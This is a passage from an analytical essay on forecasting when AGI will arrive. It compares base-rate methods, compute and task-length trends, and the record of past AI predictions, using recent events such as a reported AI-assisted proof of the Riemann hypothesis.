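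None of these calculations shows that the next large advance will be the one AGI needs. If AGI needs two such advances in sequence, the wait will be longer.

The choice of starting date causes similar trouble. Some people might date the search for AGI from about 1650, when philosophers began trying to represent rational thought with symbols, or from 2000, when computers as powerful as a brain first became affordable. Lindy's law would then give AGI a 2.6% or 28% chance, respectively, over the next ten years, compared with 12.5% for a start in 1956. Davidson considered the same dates, but with his first-trial probability of 1/300 the chance ranges only from 1.5% to 3%, because most of his scepticism comes from the imaginary failures rather than the real ones.

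The amount of effort can change as well. Ideas usually get harder to find once researchers have taken the easy ones, so the next advance would take longer than the last. Alexander replies in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that fields also attract more researchers over time, and that the two effects tend to cancel out. Since the number of AI researchers has grown unusually fast, and AI systems can increasingly help them, he expects the next advance sooner than Lindy's law suggests. This is a reasonable guess, but it relies on knowledge about AI, and someone who expected investment to collapse could argue for a longer wait in the same way.

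### A test from mathematics

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, offers a rare chance to test these methods on a proof that nobody had yet found. Armstrong and Sotala used it in 2012 as their example of an insight whose timing is hard to predict, though they thought its age suggested that nobody was about to prove it. The hypothesis was then 153 years old, so by Lindy's law the chance of a proof by 2026 was 14/167, or about 8%.

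Data on other conjectures give the same figure. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* describes conjectures that the research group AI Impacts took from Wikipedia, with the dates when each was posed and settled. The group also accounted for conjectures that were still open, since leaving them out would make the waits look too short. The results closely fit a half-life of 117 years, which means that half of the conjectures open at any time are settled within the next 117 years. The chance of a proof in the 14 years from 2012 was therefore 1 − 2^(−14/117), or 8%.

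The two methods agree here only because of the hypothesis's age. With a fixed half-life, an old conjecture is as likely to fall next year as a new one, whereas Lindy's law strongly favours the new one:

| Age of the conjecture | Chance of an answer within ten years, Lindy's law | The same, half-life of 117 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 50% | 6% |
| 50 years | 17% | 6% |
| 167 years | 6% | 6% |
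| 500 years | 2% | 6% |

The data fit the half-life well, so they are evidence against using Lindy's law for conjectures. But the evidence is imperfect because, as Bergal notes, people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it, and especially hard conjectures may become better known.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checking programs. The hypothesis had been open for 167 years. If conjectures have a half-life of 117 years, 37% of them stay open for at least 167, so the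 hypothesis was not unusually old.

The base rate had given a proof by 2026 an 8% chance, and one was found, as should happen about one time in twelve. If somebody in 2012 had instead given it a 50% chance, the outcome would favour that forecast by about 6 to 1, which isn't overwhelming. Armstrong and Sotala also mentioned P versus NP, the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check. It dates from 1971, so in 2012 Lindy's law gave it a 25% chance of being solved by 2026. It was still open in late November. The less likely of the two problems was solved, but two cases are too few to settle whether the method works. The 8% was still of some use, because a mathematician who relied on it in 2012 would not have planned on a proof by 2026 or ruled one out.

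### Forecasts made before the proof

At the start of 2026, Lindy's law and the half-life both gave about a 0.6% chance of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that year. People who were following AI expected one much sooner. In February, traders on Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?*, a small prediction market, put the chance of a proof by 2028 at about 25%, even though the rules also required publication in a prestigious journal. Lindy's law gave less than 2% for the same period. Most of the traders' 25% was for a human and an AI working together.

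Forecasts made shortly before the Riemann hypothesis was proved were too late, but they were much closer than Lindy's law, which gave even odds of a proof by 2193. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, notes that the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050 about a month before the proof. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the central estimate was 2035 only days before it. That estimate had been in the 2040s as recently as July, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Mowshowitz adds that many users don't keep their numbers up to date, so their real expectations were probably somewhat earlier.

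Forecasters had also been more accurate than the base rate on a related question. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each of seven famous problems, the Millennium Prize Problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved only one. With a half-life of 117 years, the chance that at least one of the other six would be solved within three years was about 10%. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?* put the chance at 58%. In September 2026, OpenAI solved one of the six, on the Navier-Stokes equations for the movement of fluids.

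Forecasters also changed their estimates quickly. In December 2025, traders on Manifold's market *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?* gave AI a 13% chance of solving one before 2027. By April 2026, they gave it a 29% chance.

Judgments about the mathematics itself were less useful for timing. The hypothesis is that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on a single line. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had tried and failed to prove it, but had raised the share of these zeros known to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said that a solution was no closer than it had been the week before. TechSpot quoted the mathematician James Maynard as saying that there was "no pathway" from these approaches to the hypothesis. He may well have been right about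 the approaches, since the proof built on other ideas. Alpöge's timeline, as Mowshowitz describes it, begins with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends on 16 November. In August, even an expert who understood every existing approach could not have seen a proof coming, because an idea it built on was not yet public.

Claude made a different mistake. In a forecast that Mowshowitz reproduces, Claude gave a 0.05% chance of a proof within a 40-day window and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. Lindy's law gives 0.07%, so Claude's answer was close to the historical base rate, but that rate came entirely from years when AI could not do research of this kind. Claude later recognized that it had also failed to consider that somebody might be asking because a proof already existed.

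### Several old problems in one year

The Riemann hypothesis was one of several old problems solved in 2026. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946. In July, Alpöge used Claude to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a question about polynomials that had been open since 1939, according to IBM's *AI cracked the conjecture. Humans called the play*. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that OpenAI announced ten more results on 1 August, including solutions to three other problems that Erdős had posed. On 6 October, the company released 722 manuscripts, each of which, according to Häggström, solved a well-known and important open problem.

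A list like this can mislead, because people notice the problems that AI solves and not the ones it tried and failed to solve. Researchers may also choose problems that suit AI. Fortune (2026) reports that another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, had suggested the Jacobian conjecture to Alpöge. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that the Riemann hypothesis is different because for decades people had named it in advance as a sign of dangerously advanced AI.

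The Millennium Prize Problems make a fairer test, since the list has been fixed since 2000. Mathematicians solved one of the seven within a few years and none of the others by the end of 2025. That is one solution in about 160 problem-years, counting only the years each problem was open, or about 0.6% a year for each problem. The rate in the AI Impacts data is almost exactly the same. In 2026, AI systems solved two of the six remaining problems, Navier-Stokes in September and Riemann in November. At that rate, the expected number of solutions for the year would have been 0.035, and the chance of two or more would have been about 1 in 1,900.

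Two is nearly sixty times the expected number. The sample is too small to show how much the rate rose, and an increase of less than tenfold or more than two-hundredfold would also be compatible with it. But it is hard to believe that the old rate still held.

The old rate measured how quickly mathematicians solved such problems with the effort they put in, which was sometimes surprisingly little. Scientific American's *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve* reported that few people had been working directly on the Riemann hypothesis. The 167 years it has been open therefore included far fewer serious attempts than a forecaster might assume, and AI systems can make a great many attempts in a few weeks. Davidson tried to account for such differences in effort by counting research and computing power instead of years.

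Once a rate has changed this much, nobody knows the new one. Lindy's law gives about a 2% chance that P versus NP will be answered before 2028. Mowshowitz reports that the chance on a prediction market rose from 5% to more than 50% in about a week. He considers that an overreaction, though he thinks 5% was too low.

People disagree about whether the same acceleration applies to the ideas that AGI may need. Some responded to the proof by suggesting that the Riemann hypothesis had been easier than everyone thought. Häggström quotes Nate Soares, who writes about the dangers of AI, replying that in that case much better AI algorithms might also turn out to be easier than expected. There is some reason to doubt the comparison. Computers can check proofs cheaply, but testing a new training method may require training a large model, which takes weeks and a lot of money.

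Under Davidson's formula, with a first-trial probability of 1/300, AGI has a 2.6% chance of arriving in the ten years from 2026 if each year brings as much progress as an average year since 1956. If AI makes each year bring ten times that much progress, the chance is 100/469, or 21%. If it is sixty times as much, as seems to have been the case for the Millennium Prize Problems in 2026, the chance is 62%. The choice of reference class moved the ten-year figure between 0.3% and 8%, so the speed-up could now matter more than the class. The speed-up can't be estimated from inventions that people made without AI.

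## Forecasts from trends in computing power and task length

Davidson's formula relies almost entirely on how long people have worked on AI without building AGI. Other forecasters measure progress with a quantity that has grown steadily. They estimate how much of it AGI needs and calculate when the trend will reach that level. They don't have to identify the missing insights, as long as finding each one raises the quantity.

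### Moravec and Bio Anchors

Moravec's 1988 forecast was based on the speed of computers. He was nearly right about the hardware, since supercomputers reached his estimate of the brain's computing power in 2008, but he did not estimate how hard it would be to find the right program.

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, wrote the forecast known as Bio Anchors. Modern AI systems get their abilities from training, so she asked how much computation it would take to train an AGI.

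Cotra first estimated how many operations it would take to train AGI with the algorithms of 2020. GPT-3, the most advanced AI system of the time, had taken about 10²³. Nobody knew the number for AGI, so she made several guesses from biology, which she called anchors. One was the computation a human brain performs while a person grows up. Her central estimate for the brain was 10¹⁵ operations per second, which comes to 10²⁴ operations over a billion seconds (about 32 years). A far larger anchor was the computation performed by the nervous systems of all animals throughout evolution, which produced the human brain.

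Between these extremes, Cotra considered training a neural network about as powerful as a brain. The computation required depends on how long the network must act before anyone can tell whether it did well. If one second is enough, each training example takes about 10¹⁵ operations. If the network must act for a whole day, each example takes 86,400 times as many. She considered lengths from seconds to years, gave each anchor a weight and combined them. The middle of the resulting range was around 10³⁵ operations, about twelve orders of magnitude more than were used to train GPT-3.

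Next she estimated how quickly AI companies would reach the required computing power. This depends on effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by gains in the efficiency of algorithms. Halving the computation an algorithm needs for the same result counts as much as doubling the computing power. In terms of the earlier formula, *C*(*t*) ≥ *R*(*K*(*t*)), Cotra assumed that whatever researchers learned would lower the requirement by a steady percentage each year.

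The date then follows by division. If effective compute grows 3.6 times a year, twelve orders of magnitude take

12 / log₁₀ 3.6 ≈ 22 years,

which leads from 2020 to 2042. Cotra's median was later, near 2050, partly because she expected spending to grow more slowly once it had become a large share of the economy.

### One wrong input

By early 2026, most people who followed AI closely thought 2050 seemed late. That February, Scott Alexander reexamined the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a post on Astral Codex Ten. He used Epoch AI figures that John Crox had collected in 2025 to grade a later model by Davidson.

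| | Assumed | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in computing power used for training | about 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Yearly growth in the efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Yearly growth in effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |
| Time to cross twelve orders of magnitude | 22 years | 12 years |

Most of the error came from algorithms. With that one rate corrected, the crossing takes 13 years, only one more than with everything corrected.

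Cotra took her rate mainly from a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained image-recognition systems dating from 2012 to 2019 and measured how much computation each needed to match AlexNet, the leading system of 2012. By 2019 the best system needed 44 times less, an improvement of about 1.7 times a year. Cotra chose a slower rate because researchers could work directly on a narrow test like this but could not yet test improvements on AGI. At 1.7 times a year, the crossing would have taken 18 years instead of 22, so her adjustment accounts for less than half of the error from algorithms. The rest arose because AlexNet's task was easy. Later research found that algorithms improve up to ten times faster on hard tasks, where researchers have not yet found most of the easy gains.

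Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model. But she entered it as a single number instead of a range, as the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn later pointed out, so the model did not reflect how unsure she was. The model gave less than a 10% chance to AGI arriving as early as many people now expect.

Davidson's 2023 model kept Cotra's approach but also accounted for the help that AI gives to AI researchers. Its median forecast was 2043. When Crox reran the model with the measured growth rates, the forecast was 2030.

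### What the corrected forecast proves

Alexander concludes that Cotra's method was sound but one bad input made the result wrong. He notes that AI improved mainly because companies used more computing power, as she expected, and that researchers can still express the gain from better algorithms as a multiple of computing power.

One reply to his essay argued that the requirement of 10³⁵ operations had no basis in reality. In any Fermi estimate, one guess that could be wrong by any amount makes the whole answer unreliable. More than 90% of the evolution anchor comes from nematodes, tiny worms whose brains have little to do with how hard it is to build a mind. Alexander considers this harmless because the highest and lowest anchors cancel out. Using only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized network that learns from tasks of hours to days, barely changes the date. But that anchor is also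 a guess, since nobody has shown that training an AGI takes roughly as much computation as a comparison with the brain suggests.

The years since 2020 have tested Cotra's growth rates much better than her estimate of the computing power AGI requires. Crox's date of 2030 is still a forecast. Alexander finds it reassuring that the date matches what many well-informed people expect, but they have been watching the same growth in computing power, so their agreement is weak evidence. At the measured rate, effective compute grew by about six orders of magnitude between 2020 and 2026. That was enough to rule out the smallest anchors, because AGI would have arrived by now if they were right. Nobody has measured how much compute AGI requires, so it is unknown whether the industry is halfway there or a tenth of the way.

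Even if the computing power required is a million times higher than Cotra's central figure, the forecast date is only 6 years later at the measured growth rate, compared with about 11 years later at the rate she assumed.

Alexander and his critic also disagree about the reasoning models of 2024, which do better when they work for longer on each answer and so can improve without a larger training run. The critic says this explains much of the recent speed-up and is the kind of change Yudkowsky had warned would upset the calculation. Alexander considers the change too small to matter on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude. He seems right that it did not make the trend in effective compute useless, but Cotra's model had no term for it, and it coincided with a change of pace in another trend that forecasters now rely on more.

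### How long a task can AI complete?

That trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The system itself usually finishes several times faster, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that it works for two hours.

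METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI system then attempts each task six times. Its chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β).

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% horizon and β is how sharply success falls off. METR (2026) derives from this the horizon for any other success rate *p*:

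*h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β).

If *h* is two hours and β is 1, the system has an 80% chance of completing a task that takes a person 30 minutes. If β is 0.5, the chance of success falls more gradually as tasks get longer, and the 80% horizon is seven and a half minutes. A system with a long 50% horizon can therefore be unreliable on short tasks.

Horizons grew quickly in 2025 and early 2026:

| AI system | When METR added it | 50% horizon |
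|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | about 1 hour 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | about 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | December 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | February 2026 | about 12 hours |

Wijk and colleagues found that the length of tasks AI models can complete, called their time horizon, had doubled every seven months since 2019. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time was 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. From o3 to Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled about every four months.

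The last figure in the table is very uncertain because there are too few long tasks. Its 95% confidence interval is 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). When METR (2026) enlarged its task collection in January, only 5 of the 31 longest tasks had a measured human time, and the rest had estimates. In May, METR added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

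In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but AI systems did worse on tasks requiring judgment than on coding. For example, when METR asked the systems to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

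### From a horizon to a date

To turn this trend into a forecast, someone has to decide how long a horizon is long enough. The best-known attempts come from the AI Futures Project. Its scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes AI taking over coding in 2027, then speeding up AI research until it produces superintelligence by the end of the year. The co-authors considered 2027 the most likely single year, although their medians were later. The date did not come from the trend alone. Lifland, one of the co-authors, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's timing was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing.

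The group's later model uses effective compute again. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so capable that the leading AI company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The forecaster chooses the time horizon such a system would need, estimates how much effective compute would produce that horizon, and calculates when a company will have that much. The model also accounts for AI speeding up AI research.

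Small changes in these choices can move the date considerably. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. He shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the horizon he thought an Automated Coder needed, at 80% reliability, from three years of human work to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At one doubling every four months, the lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months.

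Forecasters also disagree about whether the doublings will keep getting faster. One reason to expect this is that somebody who can manage a one-year project needs few new skills to manage a two-year one. Starting from 12 hours, with a first doubling that takes four months, the horizon reaches a working year (2,000 hours) after 30 months if every doubling takes the same time. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, it takes only 22 months. After 40 months, the horizon is infinite, because the times for endless doublings add up to a finite total:

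4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40.

With a curve like this, the starting point makes little difference. A system with a 12-minute horizon would reach a horizon of one working year only about eight months later than a system with a 12-hour horizon. In 2025 the blogger titotal criticized the *AI 2027* timeline model for using such a curve, arguing that neither the data nor theory gave it much support. METR had compared several curves for models released up to March 2025 and found that a steady exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, which also becomes infinite at a definite date. Later models have improved faster than the original seven-month trend, but a single increase in the growth rate would explain that just as well as a curve that keeps bending upwards.

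### Problems with the measurement

Even if task length grows at a steady exponential rate, each doubling may not be a similar step for AI, because human working time may not be an even scale for difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that it is, and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This is a reason to distrust comparisons between the early and late parts of the trend, but not to dismiss recent progress, since outside the range of 2 to 30 minutes the relationship was close to the one METR assumes.

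The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for failed attempts, small samples and guessed times. It found that the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. If the horizon doubles every four months, an error of that size moves a forecast date by only about five months. One untested possibility is that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger programmers, which would bias the doubling time itself.

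A bigger problem is that METR's results may not carry over to ordinary work. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, so a computer can score them. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections from METR's data with what OpenAI and Google have reported about AI's performance on their own research. At 80% reliability, the projected horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best systems in September 2026, the projection was 26.7 hours, while OpenAI's estimate works out to about 12 minutes.

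If the ratio stays at 33, it delays the date by about five doublings, or 20 months at the recent pace. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly than projected from June to October. If that continues, the delay will grow every year, and a date taken from METR's trend could be far too early.

His comparison has weaknesses, some of which he discusses. He estimated the projected horizons from a general index of AI ability, and Anthropic, which might be ahead, has not published similar data. Some of the tasks that companies give their agents may also be impossible. If more than a fifth were, no system could reach 80% success at any length, and the 80% horizon would look tiny however capable the system was. Still, the gap between 12 minutes and 26.7 hours is too large for METR's horizon to serve as a direct measure of how much research AI can do alone.

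### Faster progress at Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published evidence that AI was already speeding up its own development. METR staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR found the scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times faster since October 2025 than before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The scores come from Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many tests of AI. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier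 scores might have been too low, or that other developers might tune their models more closely to the tests.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. METR's staff say in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative.

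The finding had a large effect on forecasts. In August, Kokotajlo had given even odds that a Superhuman AI Researcher would exist before 2029. A company with such a system would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that they all now thought such a system would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They calculated that AI's contribution to the pace of progress was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) had found that measurable progress was behind it.

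Zvi Mowshowitz was not surprised. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he writes that the companies' own statements had already suggested the same thing. He notes that the acceleration is much clearer when the data include Anthropic's unreleased models. Someone forecasting from public models alone could reasonably have concluded that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump.

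A doubled pace shortens any forecast based on a trend. With Cotra's central requirement and the growth that Epoch AI measured, the remaining six orders of magnitude would take nearly six more years. They would take under three if the whole industry doubled its pace and kept it there, and less still if AI continued to speed up its own development. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) treats the finding as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. A shortage of computing power for experiments has not held researchers back at twice the old pace, but it could later.

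### Do insights arrive at a steady rate?

Effective compute has grown fairly smoothly even though researchers had to invent new methods to keep it growing. This supports the forecasters against premise 3 of the critics' argument, which says that no trend can stand in for unknown ideas. Nobody in 2020 could have listed the algorithmic improvements of the next six years, but someone who assumed they would keep coming at a steady rate would have been right that the rate was steady. Cotra was wrong about what the rate was, but she could have estimated it better with more data.

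But the trend reflects only certain kinds of insight. Researchers measure an algorithm's efficiency by comparing how much computation two systems need to do the same thing, so both must be able to do it. An idea that makes something possible for the first time has no earlier system to compare it with. Cotra recognized this and distinguished steady improvement from breakthroughs that would make it feasible to train a transformative system when it had been impossible before, but she had data only for steady improvement.

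Forecasters can also extend a smooth trend in the wrong ability. The ratings of chess programs climbed for decades until a computer beat the world champion in 1997. Extending that trend could have predicted the victory quite well, but not when computers could hold a conversation. METR's tasks cover much more than chess, and METR found similar exponential trends in several other fields, though with very different time horizons. All these tasks still leave out most jobs, which involve other people and goals that nobody can score automatically.

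The faster pace since about 2024 shows how much one idea can matter. Developers began to rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. The essay *METR Time Horizons* puts the doubling time for task length at 3.5 months for recent models, but expects it to return to seven months once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of companies' computing power. If reinforcement learning uses 1% of a training budget, a company can increase it a hundredfold while only doubling the total, but another tenfold increase would multiply the total by more than five. A forecaster who extends the 3.5-month trend for many years is assuming that researchers, or AI itself, will find another such idea when this one runs out. That may happen, but a few years of data containing one such idea can't show how often they come.

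### Where the line should end

The requirement for AGI depends more on its unknown design than any other part of the forecast does. If some finite time horizon is enough, its exact length affects the forecast surprisingly little. The dates below start from the 12-hour time horizon that METR measured in February 2026.

| Horizon that AGI needs | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
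| One working month | mid-2027 | spring 2028 |
| One working year | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| Ten working years | autumn 2029 | spring 2032 |

Raising the required task length from one month to ten working years, a 120-fold increase, delays the forecast date by only two to four years. A forecaster could therefore be very wrong about the required length and still give a useful date, so the critics' demand for a list of parts seems excessive here.

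It is also possible that no finite horizon is enough for AGI. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) that it was unclear whether any would be enough even for the Automated Coder, a much lower bar than AGI. An AI system might complete any well-specified project, however long, and still be unable to decide which projects are worth doing. METR's failure to get useful test designs from AI suggests that this could be an obstacle.

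Lifland and colleagues responded by adding two other measures, the revenue of AI companies and coding uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up programmers. They prefer uplift. If programmers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the gain is 0.5, and three doublings of the gain would make them five times as fast. Uplift is closer to what they want to predict, but the forecaster still has to say how large a speed-up corresponds to an Automated Coder, just as the time horizon needed a threshold.

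Forecasters can use METR's trend to test claims about missing ideas, at least for the kinds of work it covers. Bouchard could accept METR's data but argue that it doesn't measure continual learning, for example. But a person learns a great deal during a month-long software project, and an AI system could hardly complete many such projects without either learning too or finding a substitute. If continual learning is essential and nobody finds a way to provide it, growth in the time horizon should stall at some point. METR had seen no sign of a slowdown when time horizons became too long for its tasks to measure reliably.

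## The record of long-range predictions

People predicted dates for human-level AI long before METR or anyone else had a trend to extrapolate. The earliest of those dates have passed, so those predictions can be checked.

### From Turing to Minsky

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which a questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and has to decide which is which. He expected that by about 2000, computers with a memory of a billion binary digits would do well enough that an average questioner would be right no more than 70% of the time after five minutes. Home computers had that much memory by 2000, but no program could hold such a conversation. In 2014 a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old boy fooled a third of the judges at one contest, which met Turing's figure but impressed few researchers. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen got a much clearer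 result in 2025, about 25 years later than Turing expected. In their five-minute tests, people took OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to play a particular character, for the human 73% of the time.

The 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop set a timetable for progress in AI, though it gave no date for human-level AI. Ten people would spend a summer trying to get machines to use language, form concepts, solve problems that only humans could solve, and improve themselves. The organizers expected a significant advance on at least one of these. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) argues that this would have seemed the most reliable AI forecast of its time. The organizers included Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, and Nathaniel Rochester, who designed IBM's first mass-produced general-purpose computer. They were used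 to turning hard problems into simple models that worked, and they had divided intelligence into parts. But they badly misjudged how hard the parts were. They understood informally what a concept was, could capture a little of that in a formal model, and seem to have assumed they could capture the rest. Dividing intelligence into parts is therefore not much use to a forecaster who doesn't know how difficult each part is.

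In a 1957 talk, the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. Both took about forty years. A program proved the Robbins conjecture, an open question in algebra, in 1996, and IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. Two years later Marvin Minsky, one of the Dartmouth organizers, expected researchers to largely solve the problem of AI within a generation. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, though he disputed the quotation.

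These forecasts are famous partly because they were so wrong. In 1973, the British researcher Donald Michie published a survey that asked computer scientists when computers would show adult human intelligence. Luke Muehlhauser notes in MIRI's *When Will AI Be Created?* (2013) that the most common answer was "more than 50 years", which turned out to be correct. That answer was easy to get right because it had no upper limit.

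### What the sceptics got right

In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus compared AI research to alchemy in a paper for the RAND Corporation and predicted that the optimism of the time would fade. Armstrong and colleagues consider the paper remarkably prescient, although Dreyfus had no background in computing and seemed to deserve much less trust than the Dartmouth organizers. He took the outside view. AI research had repeatedly gone from early success to grand claims to unexpected difficulty, and he expected it to do so again. This counts against premise 3 of the critics' argument, since past cases gave a better forecast than the experts' knowledge of their own projects.

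Dreyfus's predictions about the limits of computers were less accurate. He was right that strong chess programs were a long way off, but in 1967 a program called Mac Hack beat him. He also thought that computers could not deal with the ambiguity of human language. That remained largely true for another fifty years, but today's language models deal with it routinely.

James Lighthill, an applied mathematician, was similarly critical in a 1973 report for Britain's Science Research Council. He found that no part of AI had produced the major impact that researchers had promised, and he saw little hope for general-purpose robots. The British government cut funding for the field. Like Dreyfus, Lighthill was right about the next couple of decades.

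It is hard to tell how much insight a record of long-range predictions shows. Suppose somebody had announced every year from 1956 that AGI would not arrive within ten years. The 61 forecasts made through 2016 can now be checked, and all were right, though making them required no knowledge of AI. This forecaster will be wrong only in about the last ten years before AGI arrives, when a good forecast would be most useful.

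Claims about particular tasks are easier to score. In 1989 the chess player David Levy asked participants at the World Computer Chess Championship when a program would beat the human champion. According to MIRI, 13 guessed too early, one correctly said 1997, 28 guessed too late and one said never. Eleven of the 28 said 2010 or later. The participants were specialists, and chess programs had been improving steadily for two decades. The futurist Ray Kurzweil extrapolated that trend and was almost exactly right.

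Sceptics have made similar mistakes more recently. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people to foresee AI's recent progress in mathematics. Todd recalls that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy". OpenAI solved a Millennium Prize Problem 14 months later. Some sceptics have also been wrong about what AI could already do. If Anyone Builds It cites a May 2025 *New York Times* article reporting that scientists had no hard evidence that AI could recognize irony. AI systems could often do so by late 2024.

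At a conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel of AI researchers, most of whom thought AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One named a robot putting away dishes without breaking any, and the other named scoring 80–90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences where it takes common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. AI systems reached about 90% in 2019, after the two years were over. Yudkowsky was more interested in the silence, because he thought that anyone who knew enough to rule out AGI for decades should have had plenty of two-year predictions ready.

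### Ninety-five predictions and a misread column

Armstrong and Sotala looked for patterns in a much larger collection of forecasts. Two researchers had searched the literature from 1950 onwards and found 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for AI with human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint if the predictor had given a range. Gaps of fifty years between the dates were common.

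Armstrong and Sotala used the collection to test two popular theories about forecasters. The first is that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. This theory fit poorly. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy, only 12 fell within five years of it. The second is that people always predict AI about twenty years away, which is soon enough to make their work seem important but too late for anyone to prove them wrong during their careers. This theory fit better. Of 62 predictions labelled "expert", 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33 (39%). The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed much the same pattern.

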